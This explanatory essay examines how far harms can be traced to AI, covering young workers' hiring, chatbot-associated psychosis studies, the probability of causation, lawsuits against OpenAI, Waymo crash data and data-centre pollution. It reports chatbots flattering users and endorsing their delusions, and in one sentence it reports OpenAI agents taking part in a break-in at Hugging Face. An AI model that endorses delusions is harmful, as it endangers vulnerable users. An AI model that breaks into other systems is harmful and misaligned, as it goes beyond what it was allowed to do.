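Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure. The adjustment reduced their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They suspect that differences in the data explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and define juniors partly by job title, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data and define juniors by age.

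The gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Exposed occupations of this kind include bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, though some of these jobs may be declining for older reasons, such as online banking.

Timing doesn't settle whether remote work caused the fall in junior hiring either. Remote work spread in 2020, but the sharpest fall began in 2022. Lambert and Schindler think employers adjusted slowly, as emergency arrangements became permanent. That is plausible, but the gap was still widening in 2026, so the adjustment would have to be very slow.

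The two measures are also hard to compare, because the remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure records a language model's estimates of what AI could do. If those estimates are a poor guide to real use, the analysis may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulation and found that random errors in the AI scores rarely caused this mistake. They didn't simulate systematic errors, such as scores that are consistently too high for clerical jobs that make little use of AI.

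Remote work and AI may both have caused the same loss of opportunities for young workers, with AI as a mediator of remote work's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read.

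### How much of the evidence points to AI?

The most direct evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which classify conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment in an occupation fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in use where Claude does the task. Use where Claude helps had no significant association with employment among young people and a slightly positive association among workers over 40.

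None of the other three explanations obviously predicts this pattern. But occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude may also have the most routine work, which employers could have been cutting or moving abroad anyway.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 19 points behind to 3 points ahead. The education adjustment would be right if graduates' jobs have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, but it would remove part of the real effect if a high share of graduates is mainly a sign of the kind of knowledge work that AI does well. These explanations are hard to separate using the data because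 no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates.

Dominski and Lee find in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) that unemployment among graduates in occupations more exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points. However, the government survey they use assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never found a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, these figures will miss many of the people it affects.

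Dominski and Lee also find that the fall in employment was among young workers without degrees. That weakens an argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), which questions AI's role because unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees. In Dominski and Lee's most exposed group of occupations, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree.

Studies of firms that use AI give the least support to the idea that it replaces junior workers. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. But growth may be a confounder, because a growing company has more money for AI and more reason to hire. Adopters could also take business from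 competitors that then hire fewer people, and those losses would not appear in a study of adopters alone.

Denmark has better records, which Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked to surveys of AI use in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They found almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the Danish study also found fewer young people in work, but that its difference-in-differences analysis didn't attribute this to AI. Workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at about the same rate as others. This is strong evidence against a large early effect in Denmark, but little evidence about 2025 and 2026, when the American gap continued to widen.

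Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that their results are "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. The evidence is consistent with AI adding to a decline that began for other reasons, but no one can yet say whether it has, or by how much.

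### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing data are dated records of AI use at each firm, by occupation and task, linked to the ages of the people it hires. ADP can't currently provide this because the firms in its records are anonymous, so researchers can't match them to data on AI use. The records would also need to cover remote working, borrowing and each firm's growth before it adopted AI.

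Researchers could then focus on cases where the explanations predict different outcomes. If AI reduces junior hiring, firms that adopted it but kept everyone in the office should hire fewer juniors than similar firms without AI. If remote work is responsible, the decline should appear at remote firms that never adopted AI. And if interest rates are the main cause, the decline should be small at firms with little debt and steady demand, whichever technology they use.

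A large employer could randomly choose which branches get an AI tool first, then compare how many beginners each branch hires. Growing firms tend to be keener on AI, which can skew comparisons, and random choice would avoid that problem within one company. It wouldn't show what happens to applicants the branches turn away. To find out, researchers need education records linked to later employment at every kind of firm, including new ones, so that the data include graduates who never get a first office job.

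## Can a single injury or death be attributed to an AI system?

Payroll records can't show which graduates would have found a job without AI. Doctors and courts need to know whether AI harmed a specific person, because they start with someone who has fallen ill or died. An average effect can't establish that, but under certain assumptions it gives the probability that the illness or death would not have happened without the chatbot.

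### The probability of causation

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people develop an illness in a year without a chatbot, and 15 in every 1,000 do with it. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. If the chatbot never protects anyone, ten of the 15 ill users would have fallen ill anyway, and the chatbot caused the other five cases. For one of the 15 picked at random, the probability that the chatbot was the cause is 5/15, or one third. Epidemiologists call this the probability of causation:

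probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2, the probability that the chatbot caused the harm is exactly one half, so the chatbot is the more likely explanation only above 2. In the American depression survey, the relative risk for daily AI users was about 1.24. Even if that whole association were causal, AI would account for only about 19% of the depression among daily users under this formula.

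The formula is valid only if the relative risk is free of confounding and the person is typical of the group it describes. In the earlier example of a chatbot that harmed only lonely people, the chatbot caused 120 of the 400 cases of depression among its users (30%). All 120 were among the 320 cases in lonely users (37.5%), and none were among the 80 cases in other users. A doctor who learns that a patient with depression is a lonely user should therefore raise her estimate of the probability that the chatbot caused it from 30% to 37.5%. She might change it again if she learned about the patient's drinking or family history, because the probability always describes a group to which the patient belongs.

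### When the formula gives only a lower bound

In the imaginary family of Greek gods, the heart transplant would kill six relatives and save six others, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero. But if everyone had the transplant, it would cause six of the ten deaths. Similarly, a chatbot that talks some people out of suicide and pushes others towards it could cause deaths even though the formula gives a probability of zero.

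Unless we assume that a chatbot never protects anyone, even a perfect trial can only give a range for the probability of causation. In the example with 15 cases instead of ten, the chatbot caused at least five of the 15. It could have caused all 15 if it also prevented the ten that would otherwise have occurred. The probability of causation is therefore between one third and 1.

The formula also misses illness that a chatbot brings forward. A man who would have had his first psychotic episode in November might have it in March because of a chatbot. He counts as one case that year either way, so he doesn't raise the relative risk, but his doctor could reasonably say the chatbot caused the March episode.

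In both situations the true probability is at least as high as the formula's result, provided the relative risk is correct. If confounding has exaggerated the relative risk, the result can be too high.

### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

Researchers studying AI's possible role in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, have mostly had to rely on case reports. "AI psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, describes the nearly identical term "AI-associated psychosis" as a label for reports of psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use.

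Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for such cases in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which left 73. After reading the notes, they classed 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

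The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 people in the records. The rate among people with psychosis must be higher, because the records include patients with every kind of mental health problem.

The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played in each of the 28 cases. They called it an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst, or trigger, in three, while one case fitted none of the categories. Catalyst cases may have been rare largely because the definition required new symptoms in a "previously healthy" person, and 25 of the 28 patients had already taken psychiatric medication.

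Nobody has validated this rating system clinically. The raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83.3% of cases, which shows that they read the notes in similar ways, but they could still be wrong. A note might record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's belief that his neighbours were spying on him, but it can't show how ill he would have been without ChatGPT. The 64% isn't evidence that chatbots make psychosis worse, because the raters counted a case only if they judged that chatbot use had done so.

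The records also omit any chatbot use that nobody wrote down. Some of the 28 patients with delusions about AI, and many patients whose notes never mention AI, may have talked to a chatbot without telling their doctors.

Bergson and colleagues found that 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. They suggest that people in the early phase of the illness are especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). This is plausible, but there are more mundane explanations. Doctors may ask more about a patient's daily life at a first episode than at later ones. First episodes also tend to come at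 an age when people use chatbots a lot.

An earlier draft, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The published paper is more careful and states that its design "cannot establish causation".

### Was it GPT-4o?

Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for flattering its users and agreeing with them. Bergson and colleagues note the coincidence in timing.

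But the period after the release makes up about 57% of the study. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that period. Chance alone would produce 24 or more only about once in 800 times, so the rate of recorded cases almost certainly rose. It was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before.

However, the study began the day after ChatGPT's launch, when almost nobody had used it, so a steady rate is the wrong comparison. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by the time *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* appeared. If, as a rough model, the patients' chatbot use grew in a straight line from zero at the start of the study to its highest level at the end, 18% of all use (0.43²) would have come before GPT-4o's release and 82% after. Even if every model was equally harmful or equally harmless, we would then expect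 23 of the 28 cases to come after the release, compared with the 24 observed.

Use didn't actually grow in a straight line, and nobody knows how much these patients used chatbots. But the calculation shows that growing use could explain the timing even if GPT-4o had no special effect. Doctors may also have started asking about chatbots after newspapers reported on this in 2025. And only 15 of the 28 records name ChatGPT, so the other patients may not have used an OpenAI model.

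A fairer test would count cases per user of each model. If GPT-4o was unusually harmful, the rate should have jumped when people started using it and dropped when they moved to its successors. The test would need the date each patient's symptoms worsened, which can be weeks or months before a doctor writes about them.

### The Danish records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already done a similar study at Aarhus University Hospital, which Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. They searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, dated September 2022 to June 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT" supplied by ChatGPT itself. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them.

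This is about 0.07% of the patients, five times the Vanderbilt figure, but the two studies counted different things. The Danish team included any psychiatric harm, such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that worsened when patients used a chatbot to fixate on calories. Delusions worsened in 11 patients, or 0.02%, which is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The populations also differ, and both figures depend on what staff wrote down, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

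The Danish study also recorded apparent benefits. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots for company, for informal therapy or to understand their symptoms, and another 20 for practical tasks. If some of the 32 were better off, their gains would offset part of the harm in a net estimate, as in the example of the Greek gods.

According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard thinks the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg", because staff don't hear about most chatbot use. He also says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase over time. Because some use went unrecorded, the study missed patients who used chatbots and got worse. But it also counted some patients who would have got worse anyway, and the records aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

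Clinicians' impressions don't settle it either, because they conflict. Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told Harvard Gazette that after reading the news he expected a wave of such patients at his Boston clinic but did not see one (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, 2026).

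### What a case history can show

A dated transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a delusional idea. If a user described a conspiracy in his first message and the chatbot agreed, the chatbot didn't invent the delusion, though it may have strengthened it. The start of an illness is harder to date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how mental health risk develops over many conversations, notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a crisis. These could be steps by which chatbot use leads to psychosis, or they could be its first symptoms, since someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and has more time at night to chat.

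Transcripts also show how the chatbot behaved. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* describes an analysis, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, of 391,562 messages in the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning flattering or too ready to agree, and nearly half of all messages contained delusional ideas. This is good evidence that chatbots went along with delusions. But because all 19 people reported harm, the study can't show whether chatbots are just as sycophantic with people who stay well. If they are, sycophancy might still harm vulnerable people, but it wouldn't explain why these 19 came to harm and others didn't.

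Logs can be used to establish more about the actions of software than about those of a person. In August 2026, METR used agent records to establish how many OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face (about 700 of some 1,200) and what they had written to one another. A patient's chat log contains only what he typed and what the chatbot answered, not his sleep, his medicines or his conversations with other people.

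The amount of use, or dose, is most useful for judging causation when it varies over time. If a patient's delusions grow after weeks of heavy use and fade after weeks of light use, the chatbot is more likely to have contributed, provided that the use changed before the delusions did.

Recovery after a patient stops using an AI system is more informative, and relapse after she starts again is more informative still, because she serves as her own comparison. But several things often change at once. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. Her delusions cleared after she was hospitalized and took antipsychotics. They returned three months later, after she had stopped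 the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. The chatbot use, the stimulants and the lack of antipsychotics each explain the relapse about equally well.

Doctors sometimes think another cause mattered more than the AI system. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors in the deterioration, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. Someone counting cases of harm from AI would have to decide whether to include this one.

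Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That would help establish the order of events and identify other possible causes. Logs from similar patients who didn't get worse would be just as valuable.

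### Scoring a case

Drug-safety specialists face the same problem whenever a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Here is how a psychiatrist might apply it to an invented patient, who developed delusions after two months of nightly chatbot use and recovered after he stopped:

| Question | Answer | Points |
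| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the illness begin after the exposure? | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes | +1 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | Yes | +1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the illness? | Yes | +1 |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | Yes, he also smoked cannabis | −1 |
| The other five questions | Unknown or not applicable | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

A score of 1 to 4 means "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite". A second psychiatrist who thinks the patient smoked too little cannabis to matter would give +2 instead of −1 for the fifth question, bringing the total to 7, or "probable". The scale is useful for showing where the psychiatrists disagree, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

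The labels aren't measured probabilities either. Nobody has shown that chatbots are the cause in most cases that score 7. The scale also fits chatbots poorly because two of its questions are about drug levels in the blood and the response to a placebo. Two others are about recovery after stopping the drug and relapse after restarting it, which can't happen in someone who has died. Without points for these four questions, a suicide can score at most 8, which is too low to label the chatbot a "definite" cause, whatever the transcript shows.

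### Can chatbots cause psychosis at all?

How a doctor reads a single case depends partly on whether chatbots can cause that kind of illness. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. For chatbots and psychosis, they currently look like this:

| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots and psychosis |
| --- | --- |
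| Strength of the association | Unknown, since neither records study compared users with non-users |
| Consistency | Tennessee and Denmark both have cases, but the two studies share the same weaknesses |
| Specificity | Low: reported harms range from delusions to eating disorders |
| Cause before effect | Often unclear from doctors' notes |
| More exposure, more harm | Many reports involve heavy use, but illness may also increase use |
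| Plausible mechanism | Yes, if agreement strengthens a delusion |
| Coherence with other knowledge | Fits what doctors know about delusions, but not every clinic has seen more patients |
| Experiment | Researchers have tested chatbots' replies to psychotic prompts, which doesn't show what the replies do to patients |
| Analogy | People can also strengthen each other's delusions |

The case for a plausible mechanism is the best developed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable person's heavy use combines with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to feed delusional thinking, though they call this mechanism provisional. It is easy to find plausible explanations for many associations that turn out to be false, so a plausible mechanism adds less evidence than a good estimate of the relative risk would.

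Hill wrote that none of the nine considerations on his list could prove or disprove causation, and that none was indispensable, although most epidemiologists now insist that a cause must come before its effect. He didn't intend that meeting a set number of them would establish causation. The list also applies to populations, so it can't be used to determine what made a particular patient ill.

### Why incident counts mix harm, use and reporting

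When several people are harmed in similar ways, it is tempting to count them. But the number of reports in a database depends on three quantities:

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that someone reports

In this invented example, the product becomes safer while the database appears to show the opposite:

| | Users | Harms per million users | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
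| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Second year | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Reports rise sixfold, total harm stays the same, and the risk to each user halves.

The formula also assumes that the product caused every harm that people report. When a product is popular, some of its users will come to harm for unrelated reasons. If 800 million people had the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, some 112,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some would have discussed their despair with it, and journalists could find many such conversations. A particular conversation may still have caused harm.

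A database can also present a cautious finding as a causal one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Danish study as an event in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated, followed by an explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The researchers emphasised that they had not documented a direct causal relationship, and according to Petrova, they reported suicidal thoughts but no suicides. Counting this entry alongside newspaper stories would add a study of 38 patients to reports of single events.

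### The tests that courts use

Courts have to decide cases even when the science is uncertain. American lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. The basic test for specific causation is the "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the notation of potential outcomes, the plaintiff must show that Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 for one person.

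Civil plaintiffs usually need to show only that their account is more likely than not, so some courts have asked for a relative risk above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. A fixed threshold can be unfair to plaintiffs, because the formula behind it gives only a lower bound on the probability that the product caused the harm if the product protects some people or makes harm happen sooner, and to defendants when confounding has inflated the relative risk.

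California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, though not necessarily the only cause. In most cases, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the result matches that of the but-for test. The tests differ when each of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, both can be substantial factors even though neither is a but-for cause.

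### Raine, Garcia and the growing list of lawsuits

The best-known case in California is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025. They accuse the company of distributing a defective product and failing to warn of known dangers, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it.

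Those earlier thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't show that he would have, because a death can require both an existing vulnerability and a chatbot. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, but someone can misuse a product and still die because of it, so misuse matters more to who is responsible than to what caused his death. The 100 appeals to seek help are relevant to a claim of defective design, which compares ChatGPT with a safer version of it. The court would have to consider what he would have done if the chatbot had, for example, ended those conversations. Outsiders can't check either side's reading of the chat logs because they are under seal.

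The Superior Court of California (2026) lists Raine among the cases that lawyers asked it to coordinate so that one judge would handle the questions they share. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court brought twelve cases together in February. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July the judge was still planning how to proceed, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. Four more suits followed on 14 October. The growing number of suits is weak evidence of causation, for the same reasons that a growing number of incident reports is.

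In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then allow the suit. The court was therefore willing to hear the wrongful death claim, but it had not decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

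A murder-suicide can raise a separate causal question for each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate alleges that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted this suit dismissed because the mother's estate had brought another. The judge refused, partly because whether the chatbot caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. If the chatbot contributed to the mother's death, that was also a case of interference, in which one person's exposure affects another person's outcome.

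*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). States may have an easier task because a deception claim depends on what a company told the public, so they can generally win one without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

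### Presuming causation in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes who bears the burden of proof when a claim is difficult to prove. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, which American courts have been slow to do, and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

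A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts must presume the defect or the link in certain circumstances. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect, the court presumes the causal link. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link or both, as long as the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. If a company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, such as chat logs, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

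If a European court found a chatbot defective because it kept endorsing users' delusions, a user whose psychosis had worsened wouldn't have to prove what would have happened without the chatbot. The company would have to show that something else was to blame, perhaps with evidence of an earlier illness or drug use. But the court would first have to decide whether worsening psychosis is typical of such a defect, which would require evidence about many users.

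## How well can physical harms be traced to AI?

Evidence about many users is much easier to collect for some products than for others. An American company whose driverless car crashes has to report it to the federal government, but no one is required to report a user's delusion. Whether physical harms are easier to trace than social ones depends on whether anyone has recorded the use of the system, the steps that follow and the final harm, and on whether there is a good estimate of what would have happened without the system.

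### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a very short pathway to harm. The software controls the car's movements, the car hits something, and someone may get hurt. The operator knows how far its cars have driven, and millions of people drive on similar streets, so researchers can compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, compares crash rates over 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and fewer with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where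 injury crashes were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo (2026) has since reported in a blog post that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 220 million miles.

Both analyses are the company's own. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (relative risk 0.32, range 0.25 to 0.40).

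The result depends heavily on which crashes count. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes on public roads in this period, and Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Their judgements allow three different comparisons with the human rate:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
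| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because, until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

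The second row depends on the researchers' judgement. Teoh and colleagues consider it conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they thought a person would clearly report. But police were involved in 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the excluded cases too. Across all the companies in the study, these percentages amount to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below the human one.

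The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers have to judge. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read these descriptions for every operator. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified this from the descriptions in only seven. Structured fields, such as the location of damage, are therefore safer evidence than the companies' descriptions.

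### Which human drivers, on which roads?

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Human drivers in Phoenix had almost twice as many police-reported crashes per mile as those in San Francisco, which explains much of the difference between Waymo's results in the two cities. The human rate in Phoenix may be higher partly because Arizona's reporting threshold is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California.

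Waymo also drives a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers in the study do. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

Road type is harder to adjust for. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet operating without a driver. Even so, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this.

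Some automated cars crash with nobody inside, which lowers their injury rate. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less common than those of human drivers, but 31 of its 64 crashed cars were empty. If all 64 had carried passengers, and people had been hurt as often as in the crashes of occupied cars, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74%. Across all operators, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

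The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. There were no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but at their rate we would expect only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and chance alone would produce zero about a third of the time.

IIHS is independent, but it had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Relying on them is unlikely to have changed the result, since Waymo would have had to overstate its driverless miles threefold for its true crash rate to be as high as the human one. Jang also cites an analysis of insurance claims that found substantial reductions, but Waymo published that analysis too.

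None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, and Cruise's had around 60. Waymo's figure comes from only about 14 crashes, too few to distinguish it from Uber's. Cruise has since stopped operating driverless cars, and other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

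A lower crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total. At a relative risk of 0.32, a robotaxi that replaces a human-driven car reduces crashes unless it drives more than about three times as far, including empty trips between passengers. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, all of the robotaxi's miles are extra traffic. Crash reports don't record how the passenger would otherwise have travelled.

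### Data centres and air pollution

The physical mechanism by which data centres harm health is well understood, but nobody observes the final harm. Power plants burn fuel to supply the electricity, and some data centres also run their own generators. Both release nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, which partly turn into fine particles in the air. Breathing those particles raises the risk of heart disease, asthma attacks and early death.

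*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates the health effects of American data centres. The researchers calculate that if demand grows quickly, pollution from data centres will cause about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028, at a total cost of more than $20 billion. These figures cover all computing, including services that don't use AI.

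The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much electricity data centres use in each of 14 regions.
2. Give them the same share of the region's power plant emissions, and add the emissions of their backup generators.
3. Use COBRA, a simplified model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate how far the pollution spreads and how much of it people breathe.
4. Convert the extra exposure into illness and death using results from earlier health studies.

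For small changes in pollution, the last step is roughly:

extra deaths = usual deaths × β × rise in fine particles

Here β is the proportional increase in deaths for each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. COBRA uses a low value of 0.0064 and a high value of 0.0113. In a city with 9,000 deaths a year, a rise of 0.1 micrograms would cause about six or ten extra deaths, depending on which value is right.

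Han and colleagues describe their results as a first-order approximation from a screening model, not a count of observed illness. The projected emissions are based on the environmental rules in force in May 2018, so later changes in regulation could make the estimate too high or too low.

### What would have supplied the power?

In the second step, Han and colleagues use average attribution, which assigns data centres 10% of the pollution from a region's power plants if they use 10% of its electricity. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but the causal effect depends on the marginal power sources, the plants that run more because the data centres exist.

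Suppose a region gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear plants and wind farms, which emit no nitrogen oxides and already produce as much as they can. The other 40% comes from gas plants that emit 0.5 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. The average for the region's electricity is 0.2 kg, but a new data centre would make the gas plants run more, so each megawatt-hour it uses adds 0.5 kg. Average attribution would miss more than half of the added pollution. If the data centre's owner paid for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the added pollution could be close to zero.

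The marginal source of electricity can also change over time. Han and colleagues note that demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of some coal plants, so a data centre that looks clean this year may keep an old coal plant open for several more years.

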